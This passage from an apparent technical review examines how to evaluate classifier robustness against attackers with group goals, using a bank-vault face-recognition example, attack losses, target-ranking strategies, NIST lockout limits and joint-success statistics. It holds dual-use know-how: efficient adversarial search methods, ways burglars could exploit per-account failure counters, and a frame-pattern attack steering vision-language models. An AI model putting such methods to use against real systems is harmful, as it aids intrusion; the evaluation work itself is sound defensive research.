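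The last test used the sentence-rating model, which had not been trained to resist attacks. The four goals were to make positive sentences rate as non-positive, to make negative sentences rate as non-negative, to move any sentence up the scale, and to move any sentence down it. Robustness again depended heavily on the goal, and the untargeted and targeted scores sometimes fell outside the range.

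### How far the results carry

The traffic-sign experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the one Lin and colleagues draw in their conference slides. They call group-based robustness roughly uncorrelated with existing measures and conclude that none of those measures can replace it.

Models that differ only in their random start tend to have similar untargeted scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Suppose that group-based robustness equals untargeted robustness plus unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among defences whose untargeted scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is $10/\sqrt{10^2+5^2} \approx 0.89$. Among training runs of one defence, where the standard deviation might be 1 point, it is $1/\sqrt{1^2+5^2} \approx 0.20$, even though the relation between the scores is the same. A bank choosing between a strong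 defence and a weak one may therefore learn a lot from the untargeted score even if the correlations within each architecture are low. The experiment tested the choice a developer faces among 100 runs of the same training recipe, where the untargeted score would be of little help.

"Uncorrelated" is also slightly too strong. If there were no true correlation, the correlation measured across 100 models would fall within about 0.2 of zero 95 percent of the time. A value near 0.4 would be evidence of a real but weak relation.

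The range results have a different limitation, which is that they don't separate usual scores that fall below the range of group-based robustness from those that fall above it. A score outside the range is not always a problem, because the single-input order leads us to expect lower untargeted robustness. For example, the sentence-rating model is only 55.8 percent accurate before any attack, so its untargeted robustness cannot exceed that figure, while its robustness against a narrower goal can. A low untargeted score of this kind makes an evaluator too cautious. The dangerous case is a score above the system's robustness against the goal.

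Most of the source and target sets were chosen at random, so the results show that the choice of sets matters but not where in the range a particular bank would fall. Part of the spread comes from differences in group size, since an attacker with 50 acceptable targets has more ways to succeed than one with 10, though Lin and colleagues also report large differences between groups of equal size. Real burglars might recruit people who resemble the staff, so random sets could overstate robustness. The ImageNet results are the least informative about banks, because classes such as dogs and lorries differ in ways that faces do not.

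All these comparisons used one input at a time, so they concern any-of goals. The few figures for the vault come from a later experiment on the same face model. Five burglars had to pass as three of five employees, and Lin and colleagues drew the two groups four times. Robustness ranged from 25 to 84 percent when one burglar could impersonate several employees, and from 38 to 95 percent when each could impersonate only one. The model's published score would have been 45.43 percent for every draw. Four draws on one model cannot show whether models with better untargeted scores also protect vaults better, and nobody seems to have tested that.

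### Later work on the measure

No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to apply group-based robustness to another system, repeat the comparison or dispute it. The closest work developed separately. Xin and colleagues, in a paper at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, build on older research that assigns a weight to each kind of error, and they do not cite Lin and colleagues. Shah and colleagues report robustness by source class but do not separate errors that are useful to the attacker from those that are not. Both methods score one input at a time, so neither covers the vault.

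The experiments could be repeated because the code is public (*Official Code Repository for the NDSS'24 Paper*, 2023), but the full set took several months on graphics processors. Lin and colleagues gave the conference's reviewers a version that runs on a laptop in under two hours, and did not apply for the badge that certifies reproduced results. The short version trains one traffic-sign architecture from one random start and runs each attack for a single step. It checks that group-based robustness differs from the three usual scores but does not measure its correlation with them.

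### When a usual score is enough

An untargeted score is exactly right when the attacker gains from any error on any class and the test set has realistic class proportions. A targeted score is right when each source class has one target useful to the attacker and the tester used those targets instead of random ones.

For other any-of goals, the evaluator should recompute untargeted robustness on the attacker's source classes alone. This requires no new attacks if the supplier provides results for each input. If the bank requires 95 percent robustness and the recomputed score is 97 percent, the system passes, provided the attack was strong enough to trust. If the score is 70 percent, the system could still pass or fail, because the errors may be useless to the attacker, so the evaluator has to attack the useful targets.

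The same approach can sometimes limit how likely the burglars are to open the vault. They cannot open it unless the system misidentifies at least one of their photographs. If untargeted robustness on such photographs is 99 percent and each of three burglars has one photograph, the chance that any of the three can be misidentified is at most 3 percent, whether or not their successes are independent, so the chance of opening the vault is also at most 3 percent. Each further photograph or pose the burglars can try raises this limit by another percentage point, so the limit is useful only when the system is very robust and the burglars have few tries.

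To choose between two models for an any-of goal, the evaluator can compare the lower limit on one model's robustness with the upper limit on the other's. Suppose model C withstands every attack on 85 percent of the burglars' photographs, while against model D the burglars can pass as the head cashier with 20 percent of theirs. Model C's robustness against passing as any employee is at least 85 percent and model D's is at most 80 percent, so C is better. A stronger attack could lower C's figure and undo this conclusion, whereas lowering D's figure would only support it, so the evaluator should spend most of the effort on attacking C. If the two models' possible ranges overlap, the usual scores cannot show which is better.

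## Searching for the misclassifications when many targets will do and attempts are limited

When published scores are not enough to judge a system's robustness, the evaluator has to search for the misclassifications that would help the attacker. A burglar who can get in as any of 50 employees has 50 chances of success with a single photograph, and running a separate attack for each employee takes 50 times as long as running one. Faster searches exist, but they miss some successful attacks, which makes the system look safer than it is.

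### One photograph with many acceptable targets

The thorough method, which Lin and colleagues call the "best guess", attacks every acceptable target in turn and counts the photograph as broken if any run succeeds. Their baseline that needs the least computation, the "average guess", makes a single run against one acceptable target picked at random. It underestimates real burglars, who would look for the employee they can most easily pass as.

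A gradient attack works by reducing a number called the loss, which should fall as the image gets closer to the attacker's goal. For a single target $t$, Lin and colleagues use the minimal difference (MD) loss:

$$\ell_{\text{MD}}(t) = \sum_{i \ne t} \max(0,\ z_i + \eta - z_t).$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and $\eta = 10^{-15}$ prevents a tie from counting as a success. Every class that scores above the target adds its lead to the loss, so the loss is zero exactly when the target has the largest logit. (The printed sum includes the target itself, which would keep the loss just above zero.)

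Suppose a photograph gets logits of 5 and 3 for two classes that are useless to the burglar, and 4 and 2 for two employees. Ignoring $\eta$, the MD loss is 5 − 4 = 1 for the first employee and (5 − 2) + (3 − 2) + (4 − 2) = 6 for the second. The last term is the first employee's lead over the second, which doesn't hinder a burglar who can use either identity.

Lin and colleagues therefore devised two losses for a whole set $T$ of acceptable targets. MDMAX compares the highest-scoring target with the classes outside the set:

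$$\ell_{\text{MDMAX}} = \sum_{i \notin T} \max\big(0,\ z_i + \eta - \max_{t \in T} z_t\big).$$

In the example, the best target has a logit of 4. The class with logit 5 adds 1 and the class with logit 3 adds nothing, so MDMAX is 1. MDMUL takes every target into account:

$$\ell_{\text{MDMUL}} = \sum_{t \in T} \ln\Big(\sum_{i \notin T} \max(0,\ z_i + \eta - z_t)\Big).$$

The inner sum is 1 for the first employee and 3 + 1 = 4 for the second, so MDMUL is ln 1 + ln 4, or about 1.39. Multiplying the inner sums would express the same goal, because the product is zero as soon as one target scores higher than every class outside the set. But with many targets, the product can exceed the largest number the software can store. Adding logarithms avoids this, though the loss falls to minus infinity when the attack succeeds. The gradient no longer exists at that point, so the program should save the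 image and stop.

The two losses also change the image differently. In the example, MDMAX raises the first employee's logit and has no effect on the second's. MDMUL raises both but gives the second employee's logit half as much weight. As one target nears success, its inner sum approaches zero and its weight grows, so the search focuses more on that target.

### How a search over the whole set can fail

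The target that scores highest at the start may be one the attack can never reach. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a linear classifier that has three classes and takes a single number as input. Increasing the input raises the logit of wrong class 1, but never enough within the budget to cause an error, while decreasing it raises the logit of wrong class 2 enough to cause one. An attack that follows whichever wrong class has the higher logit moves in the wrong direction from half of the starting points, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 75 percent of the time. Running the attack once against each wrong class always succeeds. If both wrong classes are acceptable targets, MDMAX is identical to the attack that follows the higher logit, so it fails in the same way, and MDMUL can fail for a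 similar reason.

Gowal and colleagues then generated a million random three-class linear classifiers and again allowed two starts. The attack that follows the leading class succeeded every time when permitted changes to the input could reach both wrong classes, but only 92.39 percent of the time when they could reach just one. A robust model leaves few classes within reach, so this kind of search tends to be weakest on the models that evaluators most want to measure accurately.

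For linear classifiers, Gowal and colleagues proved that one run per class always finds the best attack, provided that any point between two permitted inputs is also permitted. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and they constructed examples in which each method beats the other. Trying every target can therefore still miss some of the possible changes to the image.

The leading target can also change during the search. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) describes a related problem in attacks that only lower the true class's probability. The lost probability spreads over the wrong classes without favouring any. The paper proposes committing early to one class, once the ranking of the wrong classes is stable. An evaluator could do the same with MDMAX by fixing the leading acceptable target after a few steps and using the MD loss from then on.

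### What the faster searches found and what they missed

Lin and colleagues compared the four methods on the traffic-sign, face and ImageNet models described earlier. The next table shows the success of the two new losses as a multiple of each baseline's, and the time to attack one batch on a single graphics card. Each batch contained 512 signs, 64 faces or 10 ImageNet images. The times are for the largest target sets (seven signs, 50 people and 50 object classes), and the ImageNet times are for the model trained with an $\ell_2$ budget.

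| | Traffic signs | Faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success relative to trying every target | 0.62–1.04 | 0.30–1.21 | 0.62–1.15 |
| Success relative to one random target | 1.04–2.56 | 1.19–6.22 | 7.37–41.53 |
| Seconds, every target | 11–20 | 846 | 279 |
| Seconds, one random target | 1.6–2.8 | 16.9 | 5.6 |
| Seconds, MDMAX | 1.5–2.5 | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Seconds, MDMUL | 1.6–2.6 | 16.5 | 5.7 |

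The new losses are clearly better than a random target, since they take about the same time and always found more successes. The lower end of the face results does not support Lin and colleagues' further conclusion that the losses do about as well as trying every target, or slightly worse. If trying every target succeeds on 50 percent of the burglars' photographs, a search with a ratio of 0.30 succeeds on 15 percent, and the evaluator reports a robustness of 85 percent when it is at most 50 percent. The ratio of 0.30 is the worst result across many groups of attackers and victims, but a bank cannot tell in advance whether its own staff will be such a group.

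The thorough method, trying every target, also misses some successes. The ratio of 1.21 on faces means that it missed at least 17 percent of the photographs on which the faster search succeeded. (This figure conflicts with a chart caption in the paper, according to which the new losses never beat the thorough method on faces.) On the sentence-rating model, MDMAX did better than trying every target. The attack on that model is also meant to preserve the sentence's meaning, and MDMAX caused the error sooner, which left more steps for improving the wording.

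Part of the time saved by the new losses comes from comparing them with a version of the thorough method that keeps attacking a photograph after it has passed as one employee. When Lin and colleagues processed faces one at a time and stopped at the first success, the time per photograph fell from 136 to 58 seconds. MDMAX took 2.6 seconds and MDMUL 7.8, so they were about 23 and 7 times faster than this version, well short of the 50 times that the number of targets suggests. On the ImageNet model, stopping early only reduced the time from 205 to 177 seconds because the attack failed on every target for most images.

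The comparison also gave the thorough method up to 50 times as much computation, whereas Cinà and colleagues held every attack in their benchmark to the same limit. A fair test on faces would compare MDMAX run from 50 different starting points with one run on each of 50 targets. Lin and colleagues do not report such a test, so we don't know how much the extra starts would narrow the gap at 0.30.

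### Choosing a search

An evaluator can save time by running MDMAX first, then trying every target only on the photographs that MDMAX fails to break. Suppose there are 640 photographs of burglars and 50 employees. At the speeds in the table, trying every target on all the photographs takes about 2 hours 21 minutes. If MDMAX breaks 40 percent of them in its two and a half minutes, the combined test takes about 1 hour 27 minutes. It also finds at least as many successes as trying every target on all of them, because a photograph counts as broken if either method breaks it.

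At this scale there is little reason to report a robustness figure from MDMAX alone. For Dresdner Bank's 50,659 employees, however, trying every target at the same speed would take almost ten days for each batch of 64 faces. The evaluator would then have to attack only the most promising targets, and the obvious choice is those with the highest logits.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* proposes a better ranking, which divides each class's score by the size of its gradient. A target that is far behind may still be easy to reach if its logit responds strongly to small changes in the image. With this ranking, one gradient attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and several more, and it ran five times faster. Those tests counted any error as a success. An evaluator who applies the ranking to a list of employees should also try every target on a random sample of the photographs that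 survive. If many of these photographs then fail, the evaluator had tried too few targets.

### Several photographs and several different targets

The vault requires three different employees, so its attackers also have to decide which burglar should pose as whom. An evaluator who attacks all 30 pairs of burglar and employee will get the same answer in any order. Order matters when there are too many pairs to attack all of them, or when the attacker can make only a few attempts.

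Lin and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the pairs:

- **Success rates on other photographs.** The attacker runs the full attack on a separate collection of photographs and records how often each burglar passes as each employee. This ranking does not depend on the photograph used in the real attack, so the burglars need not hold the same pose.
- **Loss before the attack.** The attacker puts each unaltered photograph through the model once and calculates the MD loss for every employee. Pairs with a small loss go first.
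- **Loss after one step.** The attacker takes one step of the attack on each pair and then calculates the MD loss. This costs about one percent as much as attacking every pair for 100 steps.

In each case the attacker works down the list until there are enough different employees, skipping any whom a burglar can already impersonate. To prepare for the first method, the burglars need photographs of themselves, because the attack starts from those. These are much easier to get than the photographs of staff that Lin and colleagues suggest collecting.

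An attacker can also combine the first method with either of the others by multiplying the MD loss by one minus the recorded success rate. Suppose a burglar's photograph has an MD loss of 4 for the head cashier and 3 for a clerk. The clerk ranks first by loss alone. But if the burglar passed as the cashier in 50 percent of earlier tests and as the clerk in 10 percent, the products are 2.0 and 2.7, so the cashier ranks first.

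Lin and colleagues looked for 5 to 45 different victims on the face model and 2 to 8 on the ImageNet models. For each strategy, they counted how many pairs they attacked before they had enough successes. The table gives these counts as a percentage of the count for a random order.

| | Faces | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | ImageNet, per-pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates alone | 13.48–60.25% | 23.84–92.63% | 10.92–89.00% |
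| Best strategy | 12.41–49.19% | 0.79–4.53% | 1.26–9.40% |
| Best strategy, at least one manager | not tested | 0.89–3.41% | 2.81–9.40% |
| Best strategy, no reuse of attackers | not tested | 0.95–3.55% | 2.99–6.74% |

Ranking by success rates alone was the weakest of the new strategies in every setting. Combining success rates with a loss gave the best results on faces, but on ImageNet it was almost no better than using the loss alone. Taking one attack step before ranking usually helped. The exception was the ImageNet model with the per-pixel budget, where the loss before the attack gave a better ranking if the attacker needed only a few victims.

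On actual faces, the largest reduction in attempts was 88 percent. The paper's introduction states that burglars would need up to 99 percent fewer attempts, but that figure comes from ImageNet, where object classes stand in for people. Ranking the pairs helps most when few of them can succeed. If 9 of 900 pairs can succeed, a random order finds the first success after about 90 attacks on average, whereas a perfect ranking finds it on the first attack. If 300 of the 900 can succeed, a random order needs about three attacks on average.

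A ban on reuse causes another problem for a search that works down a ranked list. Suppose the first burglar can pass as either the cashier or the manager, and the second only as the cashier. If the search assigns the first burglar to the cashier because that pair ranks highest, nobody is left who can pass as the manager. The burglars could have succeeded with the first as the manager and the second as the cashier. An evaluator should let the search revise earlier assignments, because otherwise the search will report some vaults as secure when they are not.

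### Whether a ranking will work on another system

Earlier work gives reason to test a ranking before relying on it. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) considers an attacker who has many images, cannot see inside the model and wants as many errors as possible from a limited number of queries. The attacker first prepares altered images on local stand-in models and submits each once, starting with those that needed the fewest local steps. If this does not produce enough errors, the attacker runs a longer search on the remaining images, starting with those that have the lowest loss on the real model.

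On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, this approach needed 20.4 queries on average to find errors on 10 of 1,000 images, while running the long search on images in random order took 24,054. Most of that reduction comes from submitting the prepared images first, which would have taken only 100.8 queries even in random order. Ranking the images reduces that number by a factor of about five. To get a single error, the attacker needed 1.4 queries with the ranking and 11.4 without it.

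The loss before the attack was much less reliable for ranking on ImageNet. When *Hybrid Batch Attacks* used it to rank unaltered photographs, the first success took 32,490 queries, compared with 22,178 in random order. Lin and colleagues found the same kind of ranking very effective on ImageNet, but they had full access to the models and ranked pairs of image and target on adversarially trained models, whereas *Hybrid Batch Attacks* ranked whole images on an ordinary model. An evaluator can check which result applies by attacking every pair on a small sample and comparing the proposed ranking with a random order and with the best possible order, which takes exactly as many attacks as there are employees to impersonate.

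### From attack runs to attempts at the camera

Lin and colleagues count each full run of the attack on one pair as an "attempt", and they motivate the strategies with an alarm that goes off after a few failures. But burglars who have a copy of the model can do these runs at home and take only the successful disguises to the bank. If those disguises work just as well in front of the camera, the burglars need only three attempts there to open the vault, however many runs they did at home. Ranking saves them computing time but does not affect their chance of getting in.

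The number of attempts matters when a disguise that worked in the burglars' tests at home might fail at the bank, for example because the lighting is different or because they practised on a different model. They can then use a ranking to choose which disguises to try first, but they can hardly develop a disguise in front of the bank's camera. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises researchers for giving failed and successful queries the same weight, since failures can lead to blocking or a check by a human. It reports that "stealthy" attacks designed to avoid failures still make a few hundred of them, which is plenty to alert a defender.

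Another limitation of the percentages in the table above is that Lin and colleagues kept only sets of images in which enough different misclassifications existed. They also dropped any required number of victims that fewer than 1 percent of the sets allowed. The results therefore show how much effort an attacker needs when success is possible, but not how often it is possible. A vault that burglars could open on 2 percent of draws might have the same average as one they could open on 90 percent.

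### Why an average does not give the chance of success before lockout

Suppose a vault opens after three successful attempts but locks at the fifth failure, and burglars can choose between two orders of attack. In ten draws where success is possible, the first order always produces five failures before the third success, so it never opens the vault. The second produces one failure in six of the draws and 15 in the other four, so it opens the vault six times out of ten. The second order succeeds more often even though it averages more failures, 6.6 compared with 5.

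Password researchers had the same problem with averages. In *The science of guessing* (2012), Bonneau discusses a leak of 32 million passwords from the gaming website RockYou, in which more than 20 users had passwords that looked like random 128-bit strings. These accounts alone raise the average number of guesses per password to at least $2^{106}$. Yet most studies of password guessing have broken between 20 and 50 percent of accounts with lists of roughly a million to a billion guesses. Bonneau therefore recommends measures that allow for attackers who give up. The simplest, which he credits to earlier work by Boztaş, is the share of accounts that an attacker breaks within a fixed number of guesses.

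The same measure works for the vault. Let $F$ be the number of failed attempts before the burglars achieve their goal, with $F = \infty$ if they never can. If the system locks at failure number $L$, their chance of success is

$$P(F < L) = P(F < \infty)\; P(F < L \mid F < \infty).$$

The experiments on ranking left out the first factor, the share of draws in which success is possible. If that share is 20 percent and the burglars beat the lock in 60 percent of those draws, their overall chance of success is 12 percent. An evaluator should plot this chance for a range of attempt limits, so that the bank can see what a stricter lock would achieve.

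### Current attempt limits for biometrics

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* (SP 800-63B-4, July 2025) sets limits for systems that verify the users of digital accounts. These limits depend on whether the system has presentation attack detection, which checks that a biometric sample comes from a live person and not from a mask or photograph.

| | Without detection | With detection that meets the requirements |
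|---|---|---|
| Consecutive failures before delays begin | 5 | 10 |
| Delay before each further attempt | at least 30 seconds | at least 30 seconds |
| Consecutive failures before the system disables biometrics | 50 | 100 |

An agency may set limits lower than these maximums. NIST requires detection for face recognition, so the second column applies to a compliant face system. After ten failures, an attacker can make another 90 attempts on the same account in about 45 minutes.

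These limits work well against strangers who make no effort to resemble the user. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for such people, so ten attempts give them at most about a 0.1 percent chance of a match. Deliberate attackers can do far better. NIST recommends that tests show the system accepting fewer than 7 percent of impostors' presentation attacks. At 7 percent, an attacker would have about a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Repeated attempts with the same mask are unlikely to be independent, so the chance with one mask is probably lower, but an attacker can bring several masks.

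How the system counts failures can matter as much as the limit. NIST's general rule for failed logins counts them separately for each account. If a bank counts face-recognition failures the same way, burglars trying to pass as any of ten employees can fail 100 times before any delay. NIST also recommends disregarding earlier failures once the real user logs in. Burglars who stop at nine failures and return after the employee's next login would never reach the limit.

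When a vault camera searches all employees for a match, nobody claims an account, so the bank can't count failures by account and needs a limit for the camera as a whole. It could also follow NIST's rule that biometrics be used only with a physical device belonging to the user, such as a card. Each attempt would then name an employee, and the burglars could pose only as people whose devices they had stolen. The evaluator should then remove everyone else from the list of targets. Failures should be counted exactly as the installed system counts them, including whatever resets the count.

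## Calculating the chance that all the required misclassifications succeed

Burglars can open the vault before it locks only if their photographs let them pass as enough employees. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator repeatedly draws one photograph of each burglar, attacks every pair of burglar and employee, and records in a table which pairs succeed. The evaluator then uses the table to check whether the burglars could open the vault with those photographs. The chance of joint success, meaning that every misclassification the goal requires succeeds, is the share of draws in which the burglars could open the vault.

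### From a table of pairs to a yes or no

If one burglar may pose as several employees, the evaluator only has to count the employees whom at least one burglar can impersonate. Under a ban on reuse, three such employees are not enough, because three different burglars must impersonate them. The two rules give different answers for this table:

| | Employee $e_1$ | Employee $e_2$ | Employee $e_3$ |
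|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar $b_1$ | yes | yes | yes |
| Burglar $b_2$ | yes | no | no |
| Burglar $b_3$ | yes | no | no |

If burglars can be reused, $b_1$ can open the vault alone. Otherwise the burglars fail, because $b_2$ and $b_3$ can each pass only as $e_1$. Simple counts don't reveal this failure, since every burglar can pass as someone and every employee has at least one possible impostor.

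Such a table describes a bipartite graph, with the burglars on one side, the employees on the other and a line for each pair that succeeds. A matching is a set of lines in which no burglar or employee appears twice, so the burglars need a matching of size three. A program can find the largest matching by adding one burglar at a time and moving earlier ones when necessary. It might start by assigning $b_1$ to $e_1$. Since $b_2$ can pass only as $e_1$, the program moves $b_1$ to $e_2$ and gives $e_1$ to $b_2$. Then $b_3$ also needs $e_1$, but $b_2$ has no other identity to move to, so the search ends with two pairs.

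The evaluator can use Kőnig's theorem to check that the search did not miss a larger matching. By this theorem, the number of pairs in the largest matching equals the smallest number of rows and columns that together contain every "yes". Row $b_1$ and column $e_1$ contain all five, so no matching has three pairs.

If one of the three employees must be a manager, the program needs only one more check: whether any burglar can pass as any manager. If one can, the program can assign that pair first. Later steps may change which burglar poses as that manager, but they never leave the manager without an impostor, so the program still finds a matching of three pairs whenever one exists. For more complicated policies, the evaluator tests each minimal authorised set in turn.

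### Why pairwise success rates do not settle the question

The pairwise success rate is how often an attack causes inputs from one source class to be misclassified as one target class. These rates don't contain enough information to calculate the chance that all the required misclassifications succeed.

Five burglars want to open a vault that any three of five employees can open together. Each burglar can pass as each employee in 20 percent of draws. The burglars' chance of opening the vault depends on which burglar-employee pairs tend to succeed in the same draw.

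| What decides whether a pair succeeds | With reuse | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, separately for each of the 25 pairs | 80% | 70% |
| Only the burglar | 67% | 5.8% |
| Only the employee | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Something common to the whole draw, such as the lighting | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the chance that at least one of the five burglars can pass as a given employee is $1-0.8^5$, or 67.2 percent. The chance that this holds for three or more employees is

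$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.672^{\,j}\;0.328^{\,5-j}\approx 0.80.$$

Without reuse, the burglars fail whenever all the successes in the table lie within two lines (two rows, two columns, or one of each), which happens in about 30 percent of draws.

If success depends only on the burglar, each burglar can pass as every employee in 20 percent of draws and as no one in the rest. With reuse, the team needs one burglar who can pass as everyone, and the chance of having at least one is again 67.2 percent. Without reuse, it needs three, and the chance falls to 5.8 percent. If success depends only on the employee, three of the five employees must be easy to impersonate, which also has a chance of 5.8 percent. Banning reuse doesn't lower the chance in that case, because any burglar can take any of the easy identities.

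If a tester fixes three pairings in advance, each with a 20 percent success rate, multiplying the rates gives $0.2^3$, or 0.8 percent. Even if the pairs are independent, burglars who can choose among all 25 pairs and reuse attackers succeed a hundred times as often, or about 80 percent of the time.

The possible range is even wider, from 0 to 100 percent, when every pair succeeds 20 percent of the time. If exactly one employee is easy to impersonate in each draw, and is equally likely to be any of the five, the burglars never open the vault. Suppose instead that in each draw every burglar can pass as exactly one employee, no two burglars share an employee, and the assignment rotates among five arrangements that together cover all 25 pairs. The burglars then open the vault on every draw, even without reuse.

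### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

If the attacker needs a fixed set of $n$ misclassifications with success rates $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the chance that all succeed lies between two limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i-(n-1)\Big)\;\le\; P(\text{all succeed})\;\le\;\min_i p_i.$$

The chance that all the required misclassifications succeed is at most the chance that the least likely one succeeds, because the whole set succeeds only when that one does. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the individual failure chances, however the failures overlap, so the chance that all succeed is at least 1 minus that sum.

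If three misclassifications each succeed 90 percent of the time, the chance that all three succeed together is therefore between 70 and 90 percent. If they were independent, it would be 72.9 percent. When each succeeds 20 percent of the time, the limits are 0 and 20 percent, and the bank learns much less from them. Both limits are attainable, so narrowing the range requires data about which successes occur together.

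The upper limit also lowers the 3 percent limit calculated earlier for three burglars with one photograph each and 99 percent untargeted robustness on such photographs. If all three must impersonate someone, the chance of opening the vault is at most 1 percent.

When any $k$ of $n$ employees will do, let $r_e$ be the chance that at least one burglar can pass as employee $e$. With reuse,

$$\frac{\sum_e r_e-(k-1)}{n-k+1}\;\le\;P(\text{at least } k \text{ employees reachable})\;\le\;\frac{\sum_e r_e}{k}.$$

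The vault opens only in draws where burglars can reach at least $k$ employees, so the upper limit on its chance of opening is the average number of reachable employees divided by $k$. If burglars can reach each of ten employees in 3 percent of draws, the average is 0.3 employees, and a vault that needs three opens in at most 10 percent of draws. A ban on reuse can only lower this figure.

### Estimating joint success and its margin of error

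An evaluator who has the attack results can avoid assumptions about dependence by filling in the table for each draw and counting the draws in which the burglars succeed. This takes relatively few attacks because the same results can be reused across draws. In the face collection that Lin and colleagues used, the 60 people have an average of 128 photographs each, and a fifth of these, about 26 per person, are for testing. Attacking all the test photographs of five burglars towards five employees takes about 650 runs, and the results cover all of the almost 12 million draws of one photograph per burglar.

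Those 12 million draws still involve only ten people, so they can give a precise answer for this team and these employees but little evidence about how another team would do.

The same problem affects ordinary false match rates. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, studied tests that compare every pair of people in a dataset. Let $\bar Y_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons between persons $i$ and $j$ that produce a false match. With $G$ people and equally many photographs of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

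$$\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y_{12})+\frac{4(G-2)}{G(G-1)}\operatorname{Cov}(\bar Y_{12},\bar Y_{13}).$$

The covariance measures how much two comparisons that share a person tend to produce errors together. The first term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the second shrinks only as the number of people grows. Fifty people with five photographs each give 30,625 comparisons between different people. Under the method that Fogliato and colleagues recommend, the effective sample size for those comparisons can be as low as 25, half the number of people. In their simulations, confidence intervals calculated as if the comparisons were independent became less reliable as the number of people grew.

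The subsets bootstrap, an older method, draws people at random with replacement and keeps all of their comparisons with everyone in the original dataset. Its confidence intervals are too narrow because only one side of each comparison varies. The vertex bootstrap keeps only comparisons among the people drawn, which gives intervals of about the right width unless errors are very rare.

An evaluator can extend this approach to teams by resampling people, forming new teams from them and recalculating joint success. If the bank's staff are the only possible targets, only the burglars need resampling. A burglar drawn twice should not appear twice in one team, because using a skilled impostor twice would violate the ban on reuse. The evaluator should also attack more than one photograph per person, but resampling only photographs would leave out the differences between people, which may be the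 larger source of error.

A small face dataset supports very few separate teams. Sixty people make six separate groups of five burglars and five employees. If the evaluator draws once from each group and no team succeeds, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance of joint success is $1-0.05^{1/6}$, or 39 percent. If the evaluator keeps the same five employees throughout, the other 55 people make 11 teams of burglars, and 11 failures lower the limit to 24 percent. To lower it to 3 percent with new employees each time, the evaluator would need about 100 groups, or 1,000 people.

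Overlapping teams can make better use of the same people. But if no team succeeds, a bootstrap gives no useful interval, because every resample has a success rate of zero. In that case, it is safer to base the interval on the number of separate teams.

Lin and colleagues measured vault robustness with reuse on only four draws, and the results ranged from 25 to 84 percent. Even if the two middle results were halfway between these extremes, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the average would extend about 38 points either way.

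### When one change must work on every photograph

Burglars with separate disguises can combine any successes from different rows of the table. They lose this freedom if a single change must work for everyone, as when they put a transparent sticker over the camera's lens. Separate attacks show that for each photograph $x_i$ with target $t_i$ some change works, whereas the burglars need one change that works for all:

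$$\forall i\ \exists\,\delta_i:\ f(x_i+\delta_i)=t_i \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \exists\,\delta\ \forall i:\ f(x_i+\delta)=t_i.$$

If one shared change causes all the required misclassifications, each can also be caused separately, but the reverse does not always hold. For example, if one burglar's photograph must become brighter and another's darker, each attack succeeds separately but no shared change achieves both. The upper limit on joint success still applies, but the lower limit does not, because joint success can be zero even when both separate success rates are 100 percent. The evaluator therefore has to search for the shared change directly.

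A single change that causes many chosen misclassifications at once can be easy to find. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) attacked a standard network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. He assigned each image a random target class, then followed the gradient of the average loss to find one pattern to add to every image. With up to about 160 images, the network classified every image as its target within 200 steps.

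The result applies less to a defended system when the attacker can make only small changes, because the network had no special training against attacks and, as Fort notes, the changes were large compared with the usual limit of 8/255. At higher image resolutions, more misclassifications succeeded at once with smaller changes per pixel. Averaging the outputs of several small networks reduced the number of images that one pattern could control.

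Fort explains the result with a simple model. Suppose a random change sends each image to one of $C$ classes with equal probability, independently of the other images. It then sends $n$ images to their chosen targets with probability $(1/C)^n$. A successful change should therefore exist if each image has at least $C^n$ distinct class regions around it. For 100 images and 1,000 classes, that is $10^{300}$ regions. This number is inferred from the model, and Fort did not count any regions. Independence is a poor assumption for similar photographs. When Fort used slightly noisy copies of one image, a single change could not send them to many different classes.

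Averages can also mislead when batches are larger. With more than about 160 images, the attack controlled more images in total but no longer all of them, probably because it favoured the easy ones. If every image must reach its target, each of these batches is a failure. Fort's loss also keeps falling as the attack improves images that have already reached their targets. The MD loss does not, so an evaluator could instead add up the MD losses of all the images, a sum that reaches zero only when every image has reached its target.

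Burglars also can't know which photographs the camera will take, but Fort fitted each pattern to the specific images it had to change. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Router*, therefore looked for patterns that also work on new images. They attacked three models that answer questions about pictures, with full access to each, and changed only a six-pixel-wide frame around the image. The same frame had to produce a different chosen output for each kind of scene, for example one for trucks and another for mountains.

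With two targets, Qwen2.5-VL gave the chosen output on 93 percent of new images. This fell to 66 percent with five targets and 31 percent with nine. With eight targets, patches in the image corners, which covered less than a quarter as many pixels as the frame, failed completely on two of the three models. On driving scenes with five targets, a frame made for InternVL3 succeeded on every image used to create it but on only 61 percent of new ones. An evaluator who tests a shared change on the images used to create it can therefore greatly overestimate the attacker's success rate.

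The paper gives the example of an attacker who steers a vehicle to a chosen destination by causing a series of wrong decisions, but it reports success rates averaged over single images. If the attack must succeed on five decisions and has a 66 percent chance on each, the chance of all five succeeding is 12.5 percent if the outcomes are independent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 0 to 66 percent. Images from one journey share the same weather and camera, so their outcomes may not be independent, and an evaluator would have to count how many complete journeys the attacker succeeds on.

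### Changing several labels of one image

An attacker can also have an all-of goal for a single image. A multi-label classifier outputs yes or no for every label, so it may report a car, a cyclist and a stop sign in one photograph. An attacker who wants a vehicle to miss both the cyclist and the sign must change two outputs with one perturbation.

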